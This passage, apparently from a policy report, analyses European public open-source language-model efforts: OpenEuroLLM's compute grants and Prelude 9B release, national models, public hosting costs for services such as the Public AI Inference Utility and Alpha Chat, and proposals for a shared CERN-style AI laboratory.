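OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 as a consortium of organisations that already had staff. Its *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists universities, research institutes, computing centres and companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's LightOn, but not Mistral. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company that the American chip maker AMD bought in 2024, co-leads it. The members want to publish strong models for all the official EU languages, along with the data, code and tests, while complying with EU law.

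The consortium announced a three-year budget of €37.4 million at its launch, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. Split equally, the full budget would give each member about €620,000 a year, enough for perhaps six engineers. The project is also harder to steer than a single laboratory. It answers to the European Commission under a grant agreement and has no council of governments like CERN's. However, one member, ALT-EDIC, is a body that EU countries set up for language technology. Anastasia Stasenko, co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted at the time that such a sprawling consortium could match the focus of a small private team.

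The budget does not cover computing, the main cost, so the consortium had to apply for it to EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy and share supercomputers. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced in December, ten months into the project, that it had received more than 10 million GPU hours on four machines. The announcement does not break the total down by machine, and an hour on one can provide three times as much computing as an hour on another. The last column below shows how much training 10 million hours would allow if all of them were on one machine and its chips reached 40% of their peak speed.

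| Machine | Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | FLOP from 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo, Italy | Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| LUMI, Finland | AMD MI250X | 383 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |
| MareNostrum5, Spain | Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| JUPITER, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 989 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

If EuroHPC had divided the hours equally, the grant would come to about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It is only two-thirds of what Switzerland's grant of 10 million hours could provide at the same efficiency, because all the Swiss chips are the fastest kind in the table. The 20 members would therefore have less computing power for a whole family of models than Switzerland gave Apertus and its related research. If the chips reached only 20% of their peak, as the Swiss ones did over a realistic run, the European total would fall to 4.8 × 10²⁴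 FLOP, less than it took to train Apertus 70B.

Even that total cannot all go to one model, because a training run has to stay on one machine. With a quarter of the hours on JUPITER and 40% efficiency, the largest single run would be about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half the size of the Apertus run. The members can run different experiments on several machines, but they need software that works on both AMD and Nvidia chips, which they spent part of their first year building.

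OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes other groundwork, including a shared catalogue of training data. The consortium stores copies of the datasets on several of the supercomputers so that teams don't each have to download their own. With LAION and others, it built MixtureVitae, a dataset of permissively licensed text that matched or beat strong datasets with looser licensing rules. It also trained many models with 2 billion parameters to find out how much of each language to include. Hajič said that even after the grant, getting enough computing time for the final models was still a significant challenge.

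### The first official model

Prelude 9B came out in early December 2026, 22 months after OpenEuroLLM began. BigScience released BLOOM about 14 months after its workshop opened. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the model has 9.1 billion parameters, and the team trained it on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 of Leonardo's chips. The 6ND rule gives about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.4 times BLOOM's computation. At 40% efficiency, this would take about 1.2 million GPU hours, an eighth of the grant.

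Prelude is a base model with no post-training yet, so it cannot hold a conversation or refuse a request. In the release announcement, OpenEuroLLM promised a post-trained version within weeks. A larger model with 32 billion parameters is already in training. If it is also trained on 10 trillion tokens, it will need about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the grant should cover.

The early results are good for a model of this size. In the consortium's multilingual evaluations, Prelude consistently ranks among the strongest open models tested. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026), a German trade report based on the consortium's charts, says Prelude has the best average on German tests among the fully open models compared, including Apertus 8B. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 9B is clearly ahead in German but about level on the multilingual average. Prelude took about a quarter less computation than version 1.0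 of Apertus 8B.

The developers made these measurements themselves and did not specifically check whether the German test questions were in the training data. Base-model scores are also a poor guide to how useful an assistant will be. But a public consortium has now roughly matched a leading company's small model on one broad measure, which Apertus did not do with 70 billion parameters. The consortium did this by closely following the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3.

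English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the training text for Prelude, a European model, because most of the good training text is in those categories. Other languages share the remaining 20%. The team did more for these languages in its tokenizer, which has about 262,000 entries. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the tokenizer averaged 2.12 tokens per word on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, against 2.31 for the team's smaller version. That is about 8% fewer tokens, so the text takes less computation to process.

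The consortium also published copies of the model from different points in its training, along with the training logs. If Prelude gets Norwegian names wrong, researchers can test the earlier copies to see when the mistake first appeared. They cannot yet repeat the whole run because the consortium is still preparing to release the data from the final phase, about 2 trillion tokens.

### National models

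Many European countries have built their own models, mostly with public computing grants. Finland has FinGPT and Poro, Norway has NorMistral, and Italy has Minerva. The table shows some of the larger efforts and three from outside Europe.

| Model | Main funding | Parameters | Openness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 (Sweden) | Public grants; a private foundation paid for the supercomputer | Up to 40 billion | Open-weight | Released in 2023, now dated |
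| Salamandra (Spain) | Spanish government and EU recovery funds | 2, 7 and 40 billion | Weights and code open, data partly | Released from 2024 |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | €13.5 million from the Dutch government | Tens of billions | Access by licence, with a share of revenue for publishers | Training began in 2025 |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Singapore government | 3 to 70 billion | Open-weight | Regular new versions, now mostly built on other developers' models |
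| K2 (United Arab Emirates) | Abu Dhabi, through its AI university | 65 to 70 billion | Fully open | Released from 2024 |
| OLMo 3 (United States) | Private non-profit Ai2, with some public support | 7 and 32 billion | Fully open | Released in November 2025 |

Ai2 began with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation awarded a project led by Ai2 $75 million over five years to build open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million. The total is more than three times OpenEuroLLM's budget, and most of it supports one experienced team. The United States has funded an existing non-profit instead of setting up a public laboratory. This probably produces better models for the money, but the public has less say in what Ai2 builds. National borders matter less than the table suggests, since Ai2 trained one of its first OLMo models on LUMI, the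 European supercomputer in Finland.

The organisations behind national models often work on the shared one too. AI Sweden built GPT-SW3, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center built Salamandra, and SURF built GPT-NL with two Dutch partners. All three are members of OpenEuroLLM, which also plans new versions of Finland's Poro. Germany has several members in the consortium, and a German open model, Soofi S, also came out in the summer of 2026, according to KIberblick.

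Shared projects can also duplicate each other. The EU funds both OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM, a separate project with nearly the same name and aim. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes EuroLLM's largest model, which covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others and performs about as well as other models of its size. The European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM* lists Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, as the project's funding source, whereas OpenEuroLLM's EU money comes from Digital Europe. The two teams have cooperated, though, on a dataset of synthetic text for languages that have too little text of their own.

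### What pooling would gain

Tan and colleagues concede that Europe's single-language models "fragmented limited public resources". No project had enough computing power to build a frontier model. They add that European teams have since turned towards broadly multilingual models.

Fragmentation is a problem, but it explains little of the gap between public models and the frontier. OpenEuroLLM's entire grant, used at 40% efficiency, and the computation for Apertus 70B add up to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than the estimate for GPT-4. Including the smaller national projects would not raise the total much. Pooling these resources would have given Europe one better model, a few years behind those of the companies, and fewer models for its smaller languages. Governments would have to spend far more, as well as pool what they spend now, to get close to the frontier.

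The stronger case for pooling is that it lets countries share experience and skilled staff. The Swiss team learned only after an expensive training run that its learning rate was probably too low, and a dozen separate teams could each make the same mistake. National projects also compete to hire the few engineers who have trained a large model.

A shared model forces its owners to decide whose language comes first. Developers often settle this with a formula for how often each language appears in training:

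pᵢ = nᵢ^α / Σ nⱼ^α

Here pᵢ is language i's share of the training text, nᵢ is the amount of text available in that language, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. At α = 1, each language appears in proportion to its available text, and at α = 0, all languages get equal shares. Suppose a model will be trained on 2 trillion tokens of German and Maltese, with 1 trillion tokens available in German and 1 billion in Maltese.

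| α | Maltese share of training | Times the model reads each Maltese text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 61 |
| 0 | 50% | 1,000 |

Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that repeated text is almost as useful as new text for about four passes, after which the benefit fades. Giving every language an equal share of training would therefore waste nearly half the computation on repetition, while giving each a share proportional to its available text would leave the model weak in Maltese. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a compromise for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages, in which training alternates between equal and proportional shares. Any choice of α favours some languages over others, so a government that pays a large part of the bill has a reason to argue over it.

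Public projects have used different rules to choose their languages. BigScience chose according to who volunteered, OpenEuroLLM starts from the EU's official languages, and the Swiss team roughly followed each language's share of the web. Each rule leaves out speakers of some languages. A national model avoids this problem because its builders already know which language matters most.

National projects also have to comply with only one legal system. The EU lets copyright owners opt their work out of commercial AI training, Japan's law permits training much more broadly, and American courts are still working out the limits of fair use. If a joint project has to comply with every member's law, it can train only on data that all of those laws allow. GPT-NL's agreement with Dutch publishers, who supply articles in return for a share of revenue, would be hard to repeat in 20 countries.

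Values cause less trouble in pretraining, and they have hardly come up with Prelude yet because it has no refusals to argue about. They become unavoidable in post-training, when somebody must write down what a good answer is to a question about abortion or a disputed border. This suggests that countries could sensibly share the expensive pretraining and do the post-training themselves. AI Singapore has already done this with Apertus. This approach does not fully protect small languages, because post-training cannot cheaply make up for a language that was nearly absent from the pretraining text. The countries would still have to negotiate the language mix, but they could disagree about much of the rest and keep the same base model.

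### The builders' summits

The people who build these models have started to discuss such arrangements. The Swiss AI Initiative held the first International Open-Source LLM Builders Summit in Geneva in July 2025, and around 50 initiatives and organisations took part (Anchisi and Meyer, 2025, *open source swiss language model to be released this summer*). A second summit followed in Lausanne on 9 February 2026. Its programme includes talks from the teams behind Apertus, EuroLLM, OLMo, K2, SEA-LION and OpenEuroLLM (Swiss AI Initiative, *International Open-Source LLM Builders Summit*). Andreas Hoecker of CERN opened the day with lessons from ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider.

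EPFL AI Center's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit*, a summary of the discussion in Lausanne, reports a common complaint that the most useful knowledge never reaches a scientific paper. Teams publish their successes but keep training settings, data recipes and failed experiments in private messages and internal documents, so other teams repeat the work. Other teams need to know how a dataset was filtered and mixed, as well as having the final version. Some participants thought better software could solve this, while others warned that somebody would have to maintain the shared records for years. Sharing this knowledge is one of the cheapest forms of pooling, since it needs no treaty or new supercomputer.

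Academic careers make it harder because universities reward publications, and an engineer who spends a year making training software reliable may have none to show for it. Participants wanted universities to treat such engineers as full intellectual contributors, as some computational sciences have begun to do. CERN's experiments partly solve this problem. ATLAS papers list around 3,000 authors alphabetically, and physics departments know how to judge a career built on them. Computer science departments have much less practice at this, although the BLOOM paper also had hundreds of authors.

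Some participants argued that only a small, closely coordinated team can make technical decisions fast enough to train a leading model, while others preferred a wide network whose members try many ideas in parallel. The EPFL account treats the two as compatible, and BLOOM supports that view, since its wide network relied on a small core for the training. Hajič particularly credited the "core partners" for OpenEuroLLM's first-year results, which suggests that the project is moving the same way. A good model probably requires giving most of the money to four or five members, which a consortium of 20 may find difficult.

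Participants also discussed differences in copyright and data law, which can make training a model feasible in one country and risky in another. Some proposed lobbying governments together for clearer research exemptions. A looser idea was a "NATO of AI" with no central authority, in which countries would keep their own models but pool computing power where it made sense, agree on technical standards and share tests. This would preserve national control and avoid some duplication, but it would not produce a single large model unless the members also agreed to put most of their chips into one training run.

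The proposed coalition's name raises the question of whether Chinese developers could join. The coalition would unite partners committed to openness and democratic oversight, but the Lausanne programme also included speakers from Alibaba and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that release some of the strongest open-weight models. Prelude and Apertus both drew on Alibaba's Qwen models. An alliance that excluded Chinese developers could still download their models, but it would lose the informal exchange of know-how that the participants had just called essential.

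The organisers wanted the next meeting to turn these themes into recommendations for governments and funders, and to start setting up shared channels for technical exchange. The meeting took place in September 2026. The Swiss AI Initiative's website lists its theme as "Blueprints for Global Collaboration", the title of the earlier workshop in Lausanne.

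## Running public models for users: the Public AI Inference Utility and Current AI

The teams that met in Geneva and Lausanne publish their models as files, which most people can't use unless somebody loads them onto suitable chips, keeps the chips running day and night, and adds a chat window. Lavrovsky of the Apertus community told Swissinfo that Apertus is not a finished commercial product. Two non-profit projects, the Public AI Inference Utility and Current AI, are trying to turn public models into services that anyone can use. Both are small so far, and neither has a settled way to pay for serving millions of users.

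### What an answer costs

Copying a model with 70 billion parameters costs almost nothing, because its weights are a file of about 140 gigabytes, but running it costs money for every question. For each token of an answer, the chips read all the weights from memory and perform about 140 billion operations. They do this 500 times for a 500-token answer.

Hosts keep the price down by batching: they read the weights once and use them to produce the next token in dozens of conversations at once. This only helps when many people ask questions at the same time, so a heavily used model costs much less per answer than one with few users.

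Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) gives a rare published price for running a public model. To host Apertus in Zurich for about 2,500 simultaneous users, the Utility's engineers planned three groups of eight A100 GPUs, at about $124,000 in computing credits for three months. That is roughly $2.40 per GPU hour, or $200 a year per simultaneous user.

Suppose a million people send ten requests a day each, and a request keeps someone busy for two minutes, including the typing and reading. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the average number of people using the service at once is

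10⁶ × 10 × 2 / 1,440 ≈ 14,000.

If the busiest hours have twice the average traffic, the host needs capacity for 28,000 people. That costs about $5.6 million a year, at $200 per person, and takes about 270 chips. Each request costs about 0.15 cents.

This estimate is probably low. The 2,500 users were a target the engineers set at half the peak they attributed to Meta's Llama 3 launch. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) also implies a higher cost. The team allocated 115,000 GPU hours to Apertus for one month and compared this to the monthly use of a city the size of Geneva, which has about 200,000 people. At that rate, serving a million people would cost about $17 million a year. Models that reason in writing before they answer, as Apertus 1.5 can, cost even more to run, since five times as many tokens cost roughly five times as much.

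Even at the low estimate, serving all nine million Swiss residents would cost about $50 million a year. That is more than the one-time $20 million to $30 million it would have cost to rent the computing time for Apertus and related research.

People can avoid these bills by running a small model themselves. Liip reports that some users have run Apertus 1.5 on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Only a compressed copy of the 8B model would fit in that much memory, and the 70B model needs a server.

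### The Public AI Inference Utility

The Utility opened on 2 September 2025, the day Apertus came out, as the model's official international host, while Swisscom offered Apertus to people in Switzerland. Tan and colleagues describe the Utility as a non-profit organisation that coordinates donated computing power. Joshua Tan is its lead maintainer and is also affiliated with Current AI, so they are not neutral about it. Metagov, a non-profit research laboratory, supports the project. No government owns the Utility, so the "public" in its name refers to its purpose and to the models it serves.

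Most of its computing power comes from partners. The first partners included Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo Compute, AI Singapore, and public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia. The Jülich centre in Germany, where LAION trained its models, also handled some of the traffic.

A question typed into the Utility's chat page goes first to a router, which checks that the user is within a usage limit. Amazon's filtering software screens the question for personal data, abuse and attempts to override the model's instructions. This screening makes the answer 5–8% slower. The system then sends the question to a partner's cluster, where a program called vLLM batches it with other people's questions.

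The Utility launched with Apertus and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. It has since added EuroLLM, Spain's ALIA models and others from public institutions, and it offered Apertus 1.5 on the day of its release. It also has national system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) for Switzerland and Singapore. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) invites communities to decide what these prompts contain. The idea is attractive, but somebody still has to decide who belongs to the community and what happens when its members disagree. The Utility promises to be open about its funding and its choice of models, which helps the public monitor its managers but doesn't give it the power to replace them.

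Its known usage figures are small and hard to compare. Public AI counted more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week. Public AI's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025) records 1,534 active users, with a warning that the number is unreliable. AWS (2026), which supplies some of the servers and so has an interest in the project's success, reports thousands of daily users.

The donated capacity was much larger than this. The allocation for September 2025 equals 160 chips running all month, enough for about 600,000 people by the low estimate above. Public AI found that the Amazon credits lasted far longer than it had projected, which it attributes to efficient batching and cheaper processors. The modest number of users probably also contributed. The Utility has shown that a small team can host a public model across several countries, but not that it can attract a large number of users or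 pay to serve them.

Funding is the service's weak point. The first hosting arrangement with Amazon ran until the end of November 2025. The team then added servers with ordinary Intel processors, which can run 8B models cheaply, but the 70B version of Apertus still needs GPUs. Free access depends on donated GPU time and "advertising subsidies". The team plans paid tiers and hopes that states will eventually provide stable funding. Relying on advertising would give the service a reason to keep people chatting, a commercial practice that public AI is meant to avoid.

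Dependence on Amazon also creates a privacy risk. Conversations served from the Zurich cluster carried a line saying they came "from Zurich on AWS infrastructure". The servers were in Switzerland, but American law can require an American company to hand over data that it controls abroad. The Utility's ability to move traffic to other partners gives it some protection against losing any one of them, but does less to protect the privacy of conversations that have already passed through Amazon's machines.

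Switzerland also has an inference service on public machines. CSCS launched it with the release of Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, for its own users and, through them, the Swiss academic community. Researchers can send requests from their programs to the 70B model without setting up any chips. This suits a supercomputing centre, which already knows its users and can limit how much each one uses. Public AI argues that such centres are not set up to serve the general public around the clock, and the restriction to academics fits that view.

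### Current AI and Alpha Chat

Current AI is a better-funded attempt at the same problem. It began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 as a foundation that would make grants for public-interest AI. According to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025), it started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies, companies and other countries, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

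The total has hardly grown since. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, put the commitments at just over $400 million in July 2026, about 16% of the target. France had given €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total. Current AI had only just begun to spend, and would need to raise almost $600 million a year to reach the target by early 2030. The target often appears without this context. For instance, EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes Current AI as "mobilizing $2.5 billion".

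At $5.60 per person per year, even $2.5 billion would pay for a free assistant for the EU's 450 million people for only about one year. Current AI also plans to fund other work, including access to local datasets in fields such as media and healthcare, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*.

Its first product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus. Current AI and open-source volunteers built it in seven weeks. It is the first stage of AI Potluck, a 12-month project that aims to assemble an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source parts. The team chose Apertus after comparing open-weight models on the origin of their data, openness, governance and languages. If they had mainly compared the quality of answers, they would probably have picked another model.

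Alpha Chat is designed differently from most commercial assistants. It does not present itself as a person or try to prolong conversations. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent, and lets them see which tools it is using and delete all their data with one click. A company could copy any of these features, but one that earns money from attention has little reason to show users how much time they spend.

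Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, compares the goal to the World Wide Web, free for anyone to use. The comparison suits a CERN for AI because the Web began at CERN, but the Web's early costs were different. In the early 1990s, a university could run a web server on an ordinary desktop computer. As sites grew, someone had to pay for the servers, and on much of the Web advertisers did. A public chatbot with millions of users would need someone to pay for its servers much sooner.

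Current AI's founder, Martin Tisné, would put less emphasis on computing power. In Grand Continent's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), he argues that AI models of comparable ability are becoming commodities, so most of the value for the public lies in good local data and the products built on the models. If Tisné is right, a laboratory that spends billions on training would be producing the part least valuable to the public. Liip's comparison in Zurich supports only half of this argument. The software around the model mattered, but the models were not yet interchangeable, even for questions about waste collection.

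Responsibility for Alpha Chat is also divided. Swiss universities made the model, while Current AI and its partners operate the chatbot and manage its users' data. The project's website, AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public*, uses "owned" loosely. The code may belong to everyone, but the project's funders include Google, whose own assistant competes with Alpha Chat. A public alternative to large companies therefore depends partly on continued funding from one of them.

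### The missing feedback

A service also produces information that can improve the next model. When people rate an answer, rephrase a question or give up, they show its developer where the model fails. Developers can also show people two answers to the same question and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which one they will prefer. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

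where r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. If it scores them 2 and 1, it predicts that 73% of people will choose the first. Post-training then makes the assistant more likely to produce answers with high scores. A company with millions of users can collect new comparisons every day, including on subjects its staff would never have thought to test.

The makers of an open model see little of this. A canton runs one copy, a newsroom another and a cloud company a third, and none has to report back. Tan and colleagues describe the resulting data as "stranded across many silos". As a cheap substitute, the Apertus team used other companies' models to score answers, but this teaches Apertus those models' preferences.

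The problem is hard to fix because people choose open models partly so that they don't have to send data to the developers. Ticino's migration office is one example. The Utility also promises that, by default, it won't share users' conversations or train on them. Requiring everyone who runs a public model to send data back would help its developers but drive away some of its best users.

Under an agreement with the Apertus team, Proton, the Swiss company known for its encrypted email, has made Apertus 1.5 an option in Lumo, an AI assistant available to tens of millions of users (Anchisi 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*). Users can choose to send anonymised feedback on the model's answers, which Proton can pass to the researchers. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, called such feedback "the one ingredient that open models have been missing". The team has not previously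 received voluntary feedback of this kind from real use.

Proton keeps all other conversations private with what it calls zero-access encryption, storing them in a form it cannot read. This protects only the stored conversation, because the model has to process the plain text of a question to answer it. Proton also promises not to keep logs, share data or train AI on Lumo conversations, as 9to5Mac's *Proton launches Lumo 2.0 with image generation, memory, private web search, more* reports. Feedback is an exception to these promises that each user has to choose.

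The agreement could greatly increase the number of ratings. If users send ten requests a day and rate one answer in a hundred, the Utility's 1,534 active users in November 2025 would have produced about 150 ratings a day. If 200,000 Lumo users chose Apertus, they would produce 20,000. These rates are guesses, and people who picked Lumo for its privacy may rate far fewer answers.

More ratings will not necessarily represent the public's views, because people who volunteer feedback may be unusually patient or annoyed, and Lumo's users are not a representative sample. A thumbs-down also shows researchers only that an answer failed. To learn why, they need the question and the answer, but a question about a divorce or an illness can identify someone even after software has removed the names.

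Feedback also creates a problem for a fully open model. If the Apertus team trains version 2.0 on the ratings, publishing them would let outsiders read what Lumo's users wrote, while keeping them secret would prevent outsiders from inspecting everything that shaped the model. The team could publish only examples that users had separately agreed to release, or use the ratings to find weaknesses and then write new training examples to fix them. Writing new examples would protect privacy better but lose some of the detail that makes the feedback valuable to companies.

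### Private hosts and a laboratory that stops at training

Cheap private hosting is a good reason not to build a public service for a popular model. Several hosts compete to run Llama or Qwen, and they get enough requests to batch them efficiently. Public AI now sells in the same market, since Hugging Face lists it among the providers developers can use to access a model.

The case for public support is stronger for models with few users. At the Utility's rate, a group of eight chips costs about $170,000 a year, however much it is used. Shared among 1,534 people, that is about $110 each, compared with $5.60 in the example with a million users. A commercial host has little reason to reserve chips for a model that speakers of a small language might use a few hundred times a day. Running an 8B model on ordinary processors reduces the loss but does not remove it.

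A government could cover that loss without owning any servers by paying several private hosts to offer a public model, provided they follow set privacy rules and ask users whether they want to send feedback. This would probably be cheaper than a new public service, and the government could move its contracts elsewhere if a host raised its prices. Tan and colleagues accept a version of this idea, since they want public AI to underwrite existing hosts rather than replace them. Governments would depend on companies for hardware, but the Utility already does.

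A CERN for AI that only trained models would still reach some of the public. AI Singapore adapted Apertus without waiting for a Swiss chatbot, and Proton made it available to far more people than the Utility has. But the laboratory would depend on other organisations finding its models good enough to adopt, and they would decide the price, the privacy terms and how long to keep offering them. Without agreements like the one with Proton, the laboratory would also learn little from the people using its models.

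Serving users directly would take a small share of LAION's 100,000 chips. One percent of them, each about three times as fast as the chips in the Utility's plan, could serve between four and eleven million people making ten requests a day each. The laboratory would also need engineers on call at night, staff to handle abuse and deletion requests, and designers who could make a product people liked. LAION planned for scientists to train and study models, and its petition included none of these jobs.

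## Plans for a shared laboratory: the EU, "Airbus for AI" and the Oxford blueprint

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a joint non-profit laboratory. It is the closest governments have come to a CERN for AI, but it is far smaller than the laboratories researchers had asked for. The think tank CFG wants the EU to spend more than €30 billion on a CERN for AI. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international company instead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized countries. It is called the "Oxford blueprint" because its lead drafter works at Oxford. The EU is also giving computing time to EUROPA, a consortium that will train a single large open model.

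| Plan | Who pays | Who governs | What it builds | What it would release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA (under way) | The EU, in computing time | A consortium led by an Italian company | One model with about 500 billion parameters | The model |
| EFAI (launched) | Companies, mostly in cash; governments, mostly in computing time | A legal body of EU countries | Long-term AI research | "Open science" |
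| CFG's CERN for AI | The EU, through borrowing, or governments and companies together | Undecided in CFG's first report | Trustworthy AI, by several methods | Most research, but not the most capable models |
| Airbus for AI | Governments and investors | A company made up of national bodies | Frontier models and a service to run them | Undecided |
| Oxford blueprint | Member countries, in money, chips, data or staff | Appointed managers, with governments overseeing them | Frontier models | Whatever the founders choose; the authors assume paid licences |

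The two existing projects promise openness and have little money. The three larger plans promise less openness because they would have to earn income from their models.

### What became of the EU's promise

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Commission has since split the idea into several programmes.

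RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, grew out of the EU's plan for a CERN for AI and is the closest to the original wording. It helps scientists in other fields use AI. The Commission started it as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million and no central laboratory. In October 2026 it asked companies and foundations to contribute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to make pledges. Contributors can offer software licences or access to their models, so a scientist might get free use of a closed Google model through RAISE.

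Most of the money is for hardware. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and the Commission compared them to a CERN for AI. Each would have as many accelerators as LAION requested for its whole facility. But gigafactories supply computing power, which a company could use to train a closed model. Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027. The EU didn't open its call for bids, now for seven sites, until 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

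The Commission has asked for an open model of this scale only through the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition it opened in February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the single winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year and in return must train a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters that outperforms state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced in June that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn had won. The consortium's model will cover all 24 official EU languages.

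Cineca, the computing centre that runs Leonardo, lists open weights among the prize's requirements in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. Uljan Sharka, Domyn's chief executive, promised a "fully open-source" model within a year, according to Marchandon's *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. If the release includes the training data, EUROPA will be as open as Apertus. An earlier, smaller EU contest let winners forbid commercial use of their models, or publish their research findings instead of a model, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

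The prize amounts to only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and about a third of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar size whose weights it gave away in July 2024. EuroHPC's older machines have about 32,000 AI chips by CFG's count, and JUPITER in Germany adds 24,000. A 2.5% share is 1,400 chips, or about 12 million GPU hours in a year. The FLOP estimate assumes 40% efficiency and takes into account that many of the chips are old, but new machines joining the network would raise it.

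*歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reports that EUROPA will have about 500 billion parameters and should come out in 2027. By the 6ND rule, a dense model of that size could train on only 4 trillion tokens with this compute budget. Domyn trained its 4-billion-parameter model, Domyn Edge, on 13 trillion. EUROPA will therefore probably use only some of its parameters for each token, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does and the Commission encourages. With about 150 billion parameters active per token, it could train on 13 trillion tokens. A developer can add rarely used parameters without adding much computation, so the 400-billion-parameter minimum is a weak test. Sharka's own worries are that Europe invests too little and that European companies may not adopt the model.

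EFAI is a bigger step. Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, most of which host or are building a large public supercomputer. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), from the French presidency, reports that EFAI starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, including the chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year, ten times OpenEuroLLM's entire grant. That is about a fifth of all the hours on the 56,000 chips counted above, so unless new machines arrive, climate scientists and physicists will have noticeably less computing time. Work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research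 lab*.

The founders want to run EFAI as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body that lets at least three EU countries manage a joint digital project. This would give governments a formal say, though companies would supply much of the money. The Élysée describes the laboratory as open and its research as going "beyond large language models", into projects too slow for venture capital and too large for universities. EFAI may still not publish the weights of every model it trains. A laboratory can practise open science by publishing papers, and EFAI also aims to produce start-ups, whose investors may want exclusive rights.

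### Why CFG's laboratory would not publish everything

CFG's 2024 plan puts the cost at €31.5 billion over three years, or €10.5 billion a year, about eight times CERN's annual spending. Some €24.5 billion would go towards buying and housing 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each with two AI chips. Another €4.5 billion would employ 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year, set with competition from AI companies in mind. The EU could borrow the money jointly, as it did during the pandemic, or the Commission, member states and companies could pool it.

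The researchers would work together in one city that is pleasant to live in. The chips would go to one to five campuses with plenty of clean power. CFG opposes giving every country its own share of the chips, because long distances between chips slow training. Three to ten research programmes would compete for computing time.

CFG prefers that these programmes pursue neglected approaches, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and systems whose safe behaviour researchers can prove mathematically. It doesn't want them to copy American companies, which have years of confidential experience. The laboratory would still train large models, partly for practice and partly to earn money.

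The laboratory would have two security tiers. Most research would be in the lower tier, where outsiders could use it. Defences there would stop amateurs and opportunistic hackers. The upper tier would hold models that exceed internal risk thresholds, reports about AI threats, and some defence projects. CFG wants that tier to withstand criminal gangs and most ordinary operations by the best-equipped state hackers. Governments that wanted access would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. Countries joining from outside the EU might also have to show respect for the rule of law.

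The upper tier is meant to raise money as well as prevent misuse. CFG says the laboratory must pay for itself if the EU borrows to build it, and suggests charging for licences and for online access to closed models. Members would share the income under a scheme that rewards large contributors but also favours small countries. To repay €31.5 billion over ten years at 3% interest, the laboratory would need about €3.7 billion a year, not counting running costs, or about 18 million subscribers paying €200 a year. If it published its best model, any cloud company could host a copy and undercut it. The laboratory would therefore have a reason to keep a valuable model closed even if everyone agreed it was harmless.

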